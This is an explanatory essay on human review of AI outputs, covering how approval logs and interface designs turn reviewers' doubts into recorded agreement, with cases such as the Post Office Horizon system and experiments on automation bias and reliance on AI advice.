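# Interfaces for confirming, doubting and overriding AI outputs, and the social cost of disagreeing

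## What does a reviewer's approval of an AI output tell us?

Many organisations have an employee approve or reject an AI system's output before it takes effect. The output might be a mark on a scan, a score for a job application, a support category for an unemployed person or a piece of code. People call this human oversight, human review or "human in the loop". It is meant to catch the system's mistakes, and it also puts a named person on record as having agreed with the output.

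A reviewer's approval can carry legal weight. Under British data protection law, a decision counts as "solely automated", and calls for extra safeguards, if no person was meaningfully involved in taking it. According to *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a 2026 report from the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, the test is whether someone could exercise real influence over the decision before it applied, with the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. An employer who wants to show such involvement will probably start with the record of approvals. How much that record proves depends on how reviewers came to approve and what the form allowed them to write down.

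### The workflow and its log

Ordinarily, the system produces an output, a screen displays it with varying amounts of supporting evidence, and the reviewer confirms or overrides it. A confirmation is a recorded act, such as a click or a signature, that lets the output stand. An override replaces, rejects or reverses it. Some workplaces also allow a referral to another person or a later check. The software then logs the result, in many systems as either accepted or overridden.

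HL7, a standards body for health data, publishes CDS Hooks, a specification for connecting patient-record systems to outside services that advise clinicians. The record system requests advice at set points in the clinician's work, displays it, and later sends the service feedback on what the clinician did with it. In the working draft of version 3.0.0, HL7's *Definitions for the CDSHooksFeedback logical model* require every feedback entry to include a time and an outcome, which must be either "accepted" or "overridden". An entry for an override can also include a reason from a list and a free-text comment, while an entry for an acceptance lists the suggestions the clinician took up. The draft has no standard field for recording that a clinician accepted with misgivings, although a developer could add one as an extension.

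Data labelling, which means producing and correcting the examples AI systems learn from, often follows the same pattern. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people reviewed greenhouse gas figures from company reports. The researchers presented each figure as the work of an AI and asked "Is this correct?", with "Correct" and "Incorrect" as the possible answers.

### Four ways to arrive at "accept"

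A reviewer who presses "accept" may have done any of these things:

1. checked the output and agreed with it;
2. not checked it;
3. doubted it and let it through;
4. disagreed with it, but thought an override not worth the trouble.

A reviewer's approval provides the intended safeguard only if the reviewer has checked the output. The ICO gives the example of a recruiter who reviews every candidate's score, profile and interview responses, can also consult the CVs, and then decides who progresses. This is meaningful involvement, whether or not the recruiter agrees with the ranking.

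In a case study from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, a manager uses a recruitment tool that colours each candidate red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review all of the scores, but in practice studies the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before accepting the tool's output and rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as rubber-stamped and therefore solely automated, even though a human clicked each time. The same manager, using the same button, can therefore produce both real reviews and empty ones. The ICO does not present this as rare. According to *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, the ICO had engaged with more than 30 employers, and most of them believed that their tools merely supported human decisions.

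Reviewers may approve an AI output without checking it carefully because the effort doesn't seem worthwhile or because their employer prioritises volume. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a programmer who skims a list of changed lines as weighing the effort of a careful check against the benefit. On this account, if the harm from a missed bug seems far off, a quick look is the sensible choice, even for a programmer who intends to be careful. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, discusses Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019. Software compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and generated debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that put volume before accuracy.

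Batch approval makes it easy to see that approving an AI output is different from checking it. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) graded 150 software tools by how far an AI agent's actions with them can be reversed, and a coauthor, Shaad Sufi, made a decision on every one. Sufi gave the first nine ratings interactively, with explanations. For the other 139 rated tools, Sufi approved ratings that an AI had proposed, in batches. The paper reports this, so it does not claim independent agreement or compute the usual statistics for it. From the finished list of 148 ratings alone, a reader could not tell which ones Sufi had approved in batches.

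A reviewer who has examined an output may still be unsure whether it is right when they approve it. The scan may be ambiguous, or the file may lack a document, but the form still requires an answer. The EDPS notes that when a system works on complex or specialised data, operators may also defer to its apparent expertise because they feel unqualified to challenge it. Their approval then means something like "I can't show that this is wrong", which is much weaker than "this is right".

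A reviewer may also think the output is wrong and accept it anyway. Overriding it can take time, require an explanation or a supervisor's signature, and bring a colleague's disapproval, or blame if the decision turns out badly. Together, these burdens make up the override cost. The EDPS observes that operators may hold back for fear of the consequences, particularly if the system later proves to have been right. Between 2014 and 2019, public employment offices in Poland used a profiling algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Client advisors had formal authority to change the result, but some local managers discouraged or forbade them from doing so. This kind of acceptance is the most misleading for anyone reading the log, because it is recorded as approval even though the reviewer thought the output was wrong.

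### Automation bias and related terms

Research on why people accept wrong outputs goes back to aviation. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, working with NASA's Ames Research Center, began to study how automating tasks such as route planning and fault detection affects human judgement. They used the term automation bias for the tendency to follow automated output with too little checking. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues define it by the errors that follow when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

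Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, distinguishes two kinds of error. A commission error happens when a person follows a wrong automated instruction without verifying it or despite contrary evidence, as when a caseworker stops a benefit because the software wrongly flagged the claim as fraudulent. An omission error happens when a person misses a problem because the automation failed to detect it, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour that the software did not mark. A commission error leaves an entry in the log marked "accepted", but an omission error may leave none, because a system that raises no alert gives the reviewer nothing to accept.

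One of Skitka's experiments shows how the bias differs from carelessness. Eighty students performed a simplified flying task, some with an automated aid and some without. Those with the aid knew that it could fail and that their gauges were always right. The aid failed to prompt them about six events, and they missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid. They also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Yet across all 100 events, the aided students responded correctly to about 89 and the unaided students to about 84. An aid can therefore improve overall performance and still leave people worse at catching the aid's own errors, which is a reviewer's job.

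Reviewers who are asked afterwards how they came to approve an output may not remember accurately. Mosier and colleagues had pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, whose instruments are computer displays, fly scenarios with opportunities for both kinds of error. When the pilots later described their decisions, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A reviewer who sincerely reports having checked an output may be making the same mistake, which is an argument for recording the reviewer's state of mind at the time of approval.

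Under-reliance, the opposite tendency, means giving a system's output less weight than its accuracy warrants. For example, a stock planner under-relies on a system if they discard all its forecasts after one bad week, even though those forecasts have usually been better than their own. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people turned away from an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperformed humans overall.

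Automation bias and under-reliance are tendencies, and nobody can read a tendency off a single case. What researchers can count is results, provided that they know the right answers. Beck and colleagues use two measures:

- Undercorrection is leaving a wrong output in place, as when a reviewer marks a 2019 emissions figure as correct for 2020. The rate is the number of wrong outputs that reviewers accept, divided by all wrong outputs.
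- Overcorrection is changing a right output, as when a reviewer marks the true 2020 figure as incorrect. The rate is the number of right outputs that reviewers reject, divided by all right outputs.

Neither measure identifies a cause. Undercorrection may come from automation bias, but it can also happen because a diligent reviewer found the case too hard, or because a reviewer saw the error and said nothing.

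By contrast, any organisation with a log can compute the override rate without knowing the right answers, which helps explain its appeal as a measure of oversight. The rate is the share of reviewed outputs that people override, so a pharmacist who overrides 8 of 200 alerts has a rate of 4%. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) lists rejection and correction rates among the things to verify, because declaring that there is human oversight does not prove it. But the paper adds that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight, and calls for qualitative reviews of cases as well. A low rate is just as hard to interpret, since the system may be accurate, or the reviewer may be inattentive or afraid to disagree.

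### An invented example: 1,000 outputs

A hypothetical example shows how much can be missing from the log. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, and one reviewer handles them all. For simplicity, assume the reviewer never accepts an output they outright disagree with.

| What the reviewer did | Outputs | Wrong outputs among them | Entry in the log |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Overrode | 50 | 45 | Overridden |
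| Checked and agreed | 600 | 5 | Accepted |
| Did not check | 200 | 20 | Accepted |
| Doubted and let through | 150 | 30 | Accepted |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 950 accepted, 50 overridden |

The log shows 95% agreement and a 5% override rate. The reviewer improved the results, raising the number of correct final decisions from the system's 900 to 940. Nine in ten overrides were right, and the reviewer wrongly overrode only 5 of the 900 correct outputs (the overcorrection rate). But the reviewer also approved 55 of the 100 wrong outputs, an undercorrection rate of 55%, which can't be detected from the log. The totals would be the same if the system had made only 50 errors and the reviewer had caught them all, so a manager could easily mistake this for a good system with a careful reviewer.

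An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor comments that this agreement may reflect trust in the tool, but also raises questions about whether the officers were exercising their own judgement. We can't tell which from the percentage alone.

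The 950 acceptances fall into three groups. Of the outputs the reviewer checked, fewer than 1% are wrong. Of those accepted without checking, 10% are wrong, which is the system's own error rate. Of the 150 accepted despite doubts, 20% are wrong. If the reviewer had been able to mark those 150 as doubtful, a colleague could have rechecked them and, if the second check was accurate, found 30 of the 55 missed errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests another remedy, auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. Rechecking a random sample of 150 from the 950 acceptances would take the same work but find about nine errors.

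The advantage depends on the assumption, built into the numbers, that this reviewer doubts wrong outputs more often than right ones. If the doubts fell at random, the 150 marks would be no more useful than the random sample. Recorded doubt, meaning any mark in the record that the reviewer was not sure, also would not help find the 20 errors among the unchecked cases, because someone who has not looked has no doubt to record. The random audit is still useful for those cases.

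Even when a reviewer's doubt is justified, it may go unrecorded for two reasons. The interface may have no way to record it, so a reviewer who is unsure must press the same button as one who is certain. If the interface does allow it, the reviewer may still have good reasons to keep quiet. Raising a doubt takes extra time, a manager may dislike exceptions, and the system may turn out to have been right.

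## How do forms and buttons turn "not sure" into "yes"?

A reviewer's doubt can disappear at several points between the screen and the stored record. Reviewers may accept text already on the screen before they have formed their own view. One button may cover two questions, or the software may block further work until the reviewer clicks "yes". After the click, a clerk may turn a hesitant note into a definite code, and a developer may treat the click as evidence that the output was right. Some of the best-documented cases come from systems without AI, but AI review often uses the same kinds of form.

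### One button for two questions

The Duolingo English Test is an exam that people take at home on their own computers. AI software looks for signs of cheating, and human proctors check its alerts against the video before deciding whether a candidate broke the rules. *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval* (Ortmann Lee, 2026), written by an engineer who works on the exam's security, describes an earlier version of the screen for one kind of alert. Proctors saw a message that the software had detected headphones at a certain moment, with a yes-or-no question about whether to flag the session.

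Suppose the detector flags a candidate's hearing aid because it looks like an earbud. The detector is working correctly, but nobody wants to penalise a candidate for wearing a hearing aid, so the proctor answers "no". If Duolingo then uses that answer as feedback on the detector, it counts as a false detection, even though the proctor was judging whether the candidate had broken the rules rather than what the picture showed.

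| What the proctor sees | Was the detection correct? | Did the candidate break the rules? | Answer on the single button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headphones | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A hearing aid | Yes | No | No |
| Hair that looks like a headphone cable | No | No | No |

The hearing aid and the hair end in the same answer, and nobody can separate them afterwards. Ortmann Lee's remedy is to ask both questions and store both answers. The record for the hearing aid then looks like this:

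- Alert: headphone-like object
- Object the proctor saw: hearing aid
- Detection correct: yes
- Violation warranted: no

The people who improve the detector use the answer about detection, and the people who decide the candidate's result use the answer about the violation. Ortmann Lee does not report how many hearing aids the old screen had recorded as detector errors, or whether the detector improved after the change. The case shows that the old record was ambiguous, but not how much damage the ambiguity did.

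The same ambiguity can arise when a system's output is true but doesn't call for action. A drug warning may correctly identify two medicines that interact, but the doctor may still override it because the patient has taken both safely for years. If the CDS Hooks log shows only "overridden", a developer who counts overrides will mistake good warnings for bad ones.

Splitting the question does not by itself make room for doubt. A proctor who can't tell from the video whether the object is a hearing aid or an earbud still has to answer yes or no, now to two questions. On the old screen, a proctor anxious to avoid a false accusation would probably have chosen "no", and the log would have shown a cleared candidate and a faulty detector instead of the proctor's uncertainty. People who are unsure but must choose between two answers tend to pick the one whose consequences they can accept. That may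 well be "no" in the exam, but it is more likely to be "yes" in an office where a rejection means more work.

### Defaults and prefilled text

A default is whatever takes effect if nobody changes it. When an AI system fills in a form and a person only has to submit it, the system's answers become the defaults, even in fields the person never reads.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how people treat ready-made text as they write. Nineteen people wrote their opinion on whether social media is good for society, using an editor with an AI assistant that the researchers had slanted either for or against social media. Whenever a writer paused for about two seconds, the assistant suggested a continuation at the cursor. Right after each session, the researchers replayed it to the writer, stopping at particular suggestions to ask what the writer had been thinking.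 They also analysed logs from 1,291 sessions of an earlier, similar experiment, including 462 in which people wrote without AI.

Writers had to press a key to accept a suggestion, and it vanished if they carried on typing, so the suggestions were not strictly defaults. Yet some writers talked as though the text were already theirs and they only had to decide whether to remove it. One described the suggestions as "more like a default", and another said they would "leave it in" when they agreed with a suggestion.

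Writers who start from a blank page ask what they think, but according to Bhat and colleagues, those who start from a suggestion ask whether they agree with it. Many accepted suggestions they merely had no objection to. One accepted sentences because they "didn't contradict" what the writer was going to say. Another had planned to dwell on the benefits of social media but accepted a series of criticisms because they "weren't wrong". A reviewer who approves an output because nothing in it looks wrong is applying the same standard, which is too low when the job is to establish that the output is right.

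Some writers also read less as they went along. One read the first few suggestions in full, came to trust them, and then began accepting them without reading to the end. Writers still felt in control because they could always delete or rewrite what they had accepted. Doubts may go unrecorded this way, since someone who expects to be able to fix a text later has little reason to object to it now.

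Judging by the logs, the suggestions seem to have considerably affected what people wrote. On average, people with the assistant took about 31% of their text from it, although they finished only about 7.5% sooner than people without it. Those with the favourable assistant wrote more about subjects like global connection, and those with the critical one wrote more about addiction and bullying. If a writer saw at least one suggestion on a subject, the odds that the subject appeared in the essay were about four times as high. Even in the words writers composed themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high.

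The comparison between the two assistants is stronger evidence than the odds, because the assistant tailored its suggestions to what the writer had already typed, and some writers would have covered the suggested subject anyway. Bhat and colleagues warn that a slanted assistant that interrupts often may have larger effects than an ordinary one. The experiment shows how a person can come to accept a text without deciding that it is right, but it can't measure how many false statements people let through, because an essay about social media has no set of correct answers to check it against.

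### A "yes" that the software requires

Horizon is the accounting system that the Post Office introduced in its branches across the United Kingdom around 2000. It had no AI in it, but thousands of people had to review and confirm its figures, and the court records describe in unusual detail what the screen allowed them to do.

Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of the branches. At the end of each four- or five-week trading period, they counted their cash and stock and compared the total with Horizon's figure. If their total was lower, the branch had a shortfall. Many subpostmasters said faults in the software caused the shortfalls, and the High Court later found that Horizon did contain bugs, errors and defects.

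A subpostmaster could not move the accounts into the next period until they had dealt with the difference. Internal slides by Okafor (2021), in *Replacing the term 'Settle Centrally'*, list the choices that most branches then had on the screen:

- make good the amount in cash;
- make good the amount by cheque;
- "Settle Centrally", which moved the amount to the branch's account with the Post Office.

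None of these options means "I dispute this". According to the help text that Okafor reproduces, settling centrally "means you accept the loss or gain (unless you follow the dispute process)", and the Post Office would then start to recover the debt. An earlier version limited settling centrally to differences of £150 or more, so a subpostmaster with a smaller shortfall could only pay.

In *Judgment (No.3) "Common Issues"*, Fraser (2019), the High Court judge in a group action by about 550 people, most of them subpostmasters, found that Horizon itself had no mechanism for disputing a shortfall. Subpostmasters could ring the Helpline to dispute a shortfall, but the call had no effect on the trading statement they had to complete. Fraser gave the example of a statement containing £3,000 of disputed items, which would look exactly the same as one the subpostmaster fully agreed with.

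Corrections worked in a similar way. When the Post Office found a mismatch between a branch's records and, say, the National Lottery's, it sent the branch a "transaction correction" that altered the accounts. The subpostmaster reached the settlement choices by pressing "Accept Now". The help pages also listed a "Seek Evidence" option, but Fraser concluded that subpostmasters had to accept corrections into the statement, including ones they disputed or did not understand.

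The Post Office told the court that after a call to the Helpline, it removed the amount from the branch's trading account and recorded it as in dispute. Fraser rejected this. The Post Office's senior witness had accepted that it still treated such amounts as debts, and its internal documents used "settled centrally" to mean money that a subpostmaster owed but could not or did not want to pay at once.

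Even by telephone, people could not be sure they had reported a dispute. Mrs Stubbs, one of the claimants, had rung the Helpline many times about a shortfall, assuming that she was disputing it, when an operator asked whether she wanted to report it as "a dispute".

The Post Office relied on the stored "yes". Its lawyers argued that a completed statement was a settled account, which bound the subpostmaster unless the subpostmaster could prove a mistake in it. Fraser held that this did not apply to any period in which the subpostmaster had reported a dispute to the Helpline. He added that proving a mistake would have been impossible in practice, because Horizon did not give subpostmasters the information they needed to find one. By the time of his judgment, some subpostmasters had paid shortfalls out of their own money, others had gone bankrupt, and courts had convicted some of false accounting,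 fraud or theft.

Both sides in the case agreed that subpostmasters had to settle in order to roll the accounts over into the next period. People often describe this as having to settle in order to keep trading, but that description needs some care. In *First Witness Statement of Melanie Park* (2024), a Post Office director told the public inquiry into Horizon that a branch which does not complete the process can continue to serve customers, although the Post Office looks out for branches that have not completed it in the past 60 days. Park was describing the rules in 2024, and the statement does not establish how free a subpostmaster would have felt to leave the accounts open in 2005.

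On 13 May 2021 the Post Office renamed the "Settle Centrally" button "Review or Dispute". According to Okafor's slides, the name and definition changed but the process did not. The new definition says that the amount moves to a holding account to await payment, a correction, a dispute or further investigation. Subpostmasters who meant to pay later therefore still used the same button as those who thought the figure was wrong, and the Post Office had to talk to them to find out which they meant. In February 2023, Post Office's *The Review or Dispute option on Horizon* (2023) announced that the label would become "Review Dispute CALL BSC", where BSC stands for Branch Support Centre.

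The Post Office's response to the click probably matters more than the button's label. By Park's account, once a subpostmaster has pressed the button, the Post Office now treats the amount as a debt only if an investigation finds that the subpostmaster or an assistant caused the loss through negligence, carelessness or error, and the subpostmaster agrees. Subpostmasters can also use the button to challenge a transaction correction, which they previously had to accept before they could roll over. The Post Office issues around 10,000 corrections a month, and subpostmasters dispute about 3% of them.

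Some of the old ambiguity remained after the redesign. Park acknowledged that the statements of account the Post Office sends to branches include disputed amounts in a single total, which a reader could mistake for the amount they owe. Park also acknowledged that when a subpostmaster chooses to pay a shortfall in cash, Horizon shows no reminder to do so only if they are certain the branch caused it. A subpostmaster who pays because they are unsure, or because the sum is too small to dispute, still leaves the same record as one who has found their own mistake. A subpostmaster who changes their mind can take the cash out at the end of the next period and ask for a review.

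### Doubt that disappears in later coding

In American hospitals, specialist coders read doctors' notes and translate each diagnosis into a code from ICD-10-CM, the US version of the International Classification of Diseases. Insurers use the codes to decide payments, and researchers use them to count illnesses.

The official coding guidelines treat uncertain diagnoses differently for inpatients and outpatients. If an inpatient's diagnosis at discharge is "probable", "suspected", "likely" or something similar, the coder generally codes the disease as if the doctor had established it. This rule applies to acute, long-term care and psychiatric hospitals. For an outpatient, the coder must not code the uncertain disease and instead codes what the doctor does know, such as a symptom or an abnormal test result. Both rules are many years old and remain in the edition for fiscal year 2025.

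Suppose two patients each have a cough and a fever, and their doctors both write "probable pneumonia". If the first patient leaves hospital after an inpatient stay, the coded record will list pneumonia. If the second goes home from a clinic, that patient's record will list only a cough and a fever. The first patient now has a definite disease in the data, even though both doctors were equally unsure.

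According to the guidelines, the inpatient rule exists because the tests and early treatment for a suspected disease closely match those for an established one. A hospital that treats a patient for probable pneumonia does much the same work as if the diagnosis were certain, so the code describes the care fairly. For some diseases, including HIV and COVID-19, the guidelines require a confirmed diagnosis even for inpatients. Problems arise when somebody uses the codes for another purpose, such as counting how many patients had pneumonia or training a model to recognise it.

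The doctor in this example recorded their uncertainty, as a doubtful reviewer should. The form allowed this, and the word "probable" is still in the notes. It is missing only from the part of the record that most other people use. If an AI tool had drafted "pneumonia" and the doctor had changed it to "probable pneumonia" before signing, the correction would not have affected the code for an inpatient. Anyone comparing the AI's draft with the coded diagnosis would find perfect agreement, even though the doctor had corrected the draft.

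### Acceptance clicks as training data

Finally, a user's doubt can be lost when a developer uses old decisions to build a new model. Many AI systems learn from labelled examples, and a log of accepted and rejected outputs looks like a large supply of labels, already paid for. Ortmann Lee encourages developers to think of every interaction as a label, but warns that many systems stop recording too early, so when a user accepts an output and then rewrites or deletes it, the log shows only the acceptance.

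A programmer's use of a coding assistant shows how this could affect the next model:

1. The assistant proposes a function. The programmer accepts it, perhaps only to get it into the file and try it out.
2. The software logs the request, the proposed function and the word "accepted".
3. The programmer finds that the function fails when a list is empty, and rewrites it. The log does not change.
4. The assistant's developer collects the accepted outputs and uses them as examples of good answers.
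5. Training on those examples makes the next model more likely to propose similar code in response to similar requests, including the fault.
6. Other programmers accept the faulty code and repair it in the same way, which adds more false examples to the log.

Ortmann Lee describes a vicious circle in which a confident output leads people to approve it without checking, the system logs their approval as truth, and the next model becomes even more confident. There could be many such false confirmations. In one experiment, Duolingo's trained proctors upheld half of the fake cheating alerts, and a programmer interrupted by a coding agent over every file can start approving by reflex. But Ortmann Lee argues from examples and does not measure any model before and after training on such clicks. The size of the effect would depend on how much of the training data comes from clicks and how often people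 correct what they have accepted.

The invented reviewer from the earlier example handled 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, and made the right final decision in 940 cases. If the developer uses those decisions as an answer key for testing the next model, the key will contain 60 wrong answers, 55 from errors the reviewer accepted and 5 from correct outputs the reviewer wrongly changed. The existing system would match the key in the 950 cases where the reviewer accepted its output, while a new system that was always right would match it in only 940.

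If the reviewer made 20 of the good corrections by accepting the output and then editing it, and the log recorded nothing after the click to accept, the 20 original errors would also enter the answer key as correct.

| | Log keeps every correction | Log misses 20 corrections |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong answers in the key | 60 | 80 |
| Score of the existing system, which is right 90% of the time | 95% | 97% |
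| Score of a system that is always right | 94% | 92% |

In both cases the developer would conclude that the perfect system was worse. Each missing correction also widens the gap by raising the score of the system that made the error and lowering the score of a system that avoids it.

Training on the same decisions has a less dramatic result. If the log keeps every correction, a model that learned the reviewer's answers perfectly would be right 94% of the time, up from 90%. So the loop doesn't necessarily make a model worse, though Ortmann Lee's account might suggest that it does. The model would stop making the errors that the reviewer caught but would still make the ones that the reviewer let through. If the same reviewer then judged its outputs in the same way, they would override nothing. The log would show complete agreement even though 60 in every 1,000 answers were wrong, and the next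 model would have no corrections to learn from.

Half of the 60 wrong answers in the key are errors that the reviewer doubted but accepted. If the log had recorded those doubts, the developer could have left the doubtful cases out of the training data.

As a remedy, Ortmann Lee proposes storing the difference between what the system suggested and what the user kept. That would catch the programmer's rewritten function, but an edit is not always a correction. The writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed often changed accepted text just to make it sound more like themselves, for instance by replacing "however" with "but". One writer accepted the sentence "overall, social media is good for society" and then deleted "overall", later explaining that they weren't sure whether the benefits outweighed the harms. Both edits change a single word, and the researchers could distinguish the matter of taste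 from the real doubt about the claim only because they had asked.

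## How often do reviewers approve AI outputs that are wrong?

The invented reviewer approved 55 of 100 wrong outputs. Researchers measure how often real people do this by giving them tasks with known answers, often planting the errors themselves. Their headline figures vary widely. Duolingo's proctors upheld half of the fake alerts, people in another experiment followed wrong AI answers about 80% of the time, and pathologists in a third had an "automation bias rate" of 7%. Much of the difference comes from the teams using different denominators.

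### 80% or 7% of what?

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) of the Wharton School gave people seven short reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer some problems correctly and give the tempting wrong answer to others, each time with a short explanation.

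When the chatbot was set to give a wrong answer, people consulted it 52.8% of the time. When they did, they followed its answer 79.8% of the time, which Shaw and Nave call "cognitive surrender". For every 100 problems where the chatbot was wrong, people therefore followed it on about 42, rejected its answer on about 11 and didn't consult it on about 47. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* reported that people accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time, without the qualification that this counts only the problems on which they consulted the chatbot.

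The 80% figure comes from people who chose to consult the chatbot, so it may well be too high for a workplace where reviewers see every output whether or not they asked for it. People who trusted AI more consulted the chatbot more often and were also more likely to follow it when it was wrong.

Some people who followed the chatbot's wrong answer would have made the same mistake alone, because that answer was the tempting one. People working alone got 45.8% of the problems right, compared with 31.5% when the chatbot was available but wrong and 71.0% when it was available and right. Access to a wrong chatbot therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, much less than the 80% rate of following wrong answers might suggest. People were also somewhat selective, rejecting 20.2% of the wrong answers they had asked for and 7.3% of the right ones.

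The 7% comes from *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), in which 28 pathology experts, just over half with more than 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They worked alone first, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with predictions from an AI system that was highly accurate on about half of the images. Some genetic tests need a minimum share of tumour cells to work reliably, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of a 25% threshold.

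The experts made 560 estimates with the AI's help. In 38 of these (7%), an expert who had been right alone moved to the wrong side of the threshold along with a wrong prediction. The 7% is the share of all estimates with a new error, not an undercorrection rate. Because the 560 include every case in which the prediction was right and could not have misled anyone, the experts must have followed more than 7% of the predictions that could have misled them.

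In another 29 cases, a correct prediction moved an expert from the wrong side of the threshold to the right one. Harmful switches outnumbered these helpful ones 38 to 29, but the estimates as a whole improved. Without a time limit, their average distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 points to 11.7. The experiment had no group that repeated the task without AI, so some of the harmful switches may have happened simply because experts looked at a difficult image a second time.

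### Which errors get through

An error's direction can matter as much as its size. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to check a mark of 5 out of 10 on a student's exercise. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an algorithm had. A list beside the exercise showed which of its five parts were correct. In one version, four parts were correct, so the student deserved 8 and the mark was too harsh. In the other, only one was correct, so the student deserved 2 and the mark was too lenient.

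Each teacher then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the deserved mark. They call this distance the grading fairness gap.

| Error in the original mark | Average gap, "colleague" label | Average gap, "AI" label | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 larger under the AI label |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | No reliable difference |

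The widely quoted figure of 22% applies only to marks that were too harsh. It is the adjusted difference of 0.30 points as a share of 1.38. The adjustment accounts for things like the teachers' age, subject and region, and without it the two averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. The estimate for lenient marks is too imprecise to rule out an effect of the same size, although a joint analysis found that the label mattered more for harsh marks.

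The 22% also refers to how much of the error remained, not to how many more teachers approved the wrong mark. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, a summary from one author's university, instead describes the label as reducing the likelihood of correction. A teacher who left the 5 alone would be three points out. On average, teachers looking at a harsh mark removed only about half of the error, whoever they thought had made it, even though the list in front of them made the correct mark almost obvious. That seems to me a bigger failure of checking than the extra error linked to the AI label, though some teachers may have been exercising judgement, for instance by giving credit for effort.

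Professor Megalokonomou told Monash Business School that the asymmetry arises because when an AI is strict, "people read that as competence". The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the asymmetry, because the researchers asked about the grader's ability only after the teachers had given their marks. Teachers also rated the AI's ability below the colleague's even when the mark was harsh, though by a smaller margin.

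The AI label had a clear effect among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, and little or none among the others. Goulas and colleagues caution that the differences between these groups are uncertain. Still, the results don't support the idea that people who are comfortable with technology will check it better.

Even people with formal training in AI can still accept its errors. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as conventional resources. For a random half of the physicians, the researchers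 had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the participants consulted the AI, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

Three assessors who did not know which group a physician was in scored the reasoning. Physicians with sound AI recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those with some faulty ones averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Since half of the second group's recommendations were sound, these averages probably understate the harm in cases with faulty ones. Every physician had the training and access to the AI, so the trial can't show whether the training helped or how physicians would have done without AI.

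Time pressure did not make people follow wrong advice more often in two of these experiments. Rosbach and colleagues had the pathologists make half of their estimates under a ten-second countdown, and harmful switches occurred in 19 of 280 cases both with and without it. Shaw and Nave gave some of the 485 people in their second experiment 30 seconds per problem. When people asked for an answer and it was wrong, those with the time limit followed it 72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% for those without one.

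The countdown seemed to make the pathologists' errors worse. In the harmful switches, their estimates were on average 27.8 points from the truth under time pressure and 19.4 points without it. The comparison is rough because there were only 19 cases in each condition, but it is consistent with the finding that the pathologists gave the AI's predictions more weight when they were short of time. Rosbach and colleagues point out that the pressure in a real laboratory comes from the number of cases, which a countdown may not imitate well.

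### AI advice can remove the doubt itself

Reviewers can record doubt only if they feel it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI system nearly always got wrong, so its accuracy gave participants no good reason to rely on it.

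In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, and people who could ask the AI declined 6%. In the fourth experiment, the advice appeared on the screen automatically, as it does in most review tools. With no money at stake, people who saw the advice declined 1% of the questions, compared with 35% for people who didn't.

In the second experiment, when people weren't paid for accuracy, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76. Rewarding right answers and charging for wrong ones made people consult the AI less and answer more accurately, but did little to make them say "I don't know" more often. In the third experiment, where people were reminded of the money before every question, those with AI declined to answer 8% of the questions, compared with 41% for those without it.

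These questions were designed to trap people, and an ordinary tool that is usually right would do much less harm. But confidence also rose in the other experiments. Shaw and Nave's participants were more confident with the chatbot than without it (77% against 65%), although about half of its answers were wrong. The pathologists also became more confident. They relied on the AI more when they were more confident in their AI-aided estimate, and slightly less when they had been more confident before seeing the AI's output. A reviewer's confidence may therefore be more informative if they state it before they see the output.

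### People who give AI too little weight

So far the evidence suggests that reviewers trust AI too much. Other experiments, some of them larger, find the opposite.

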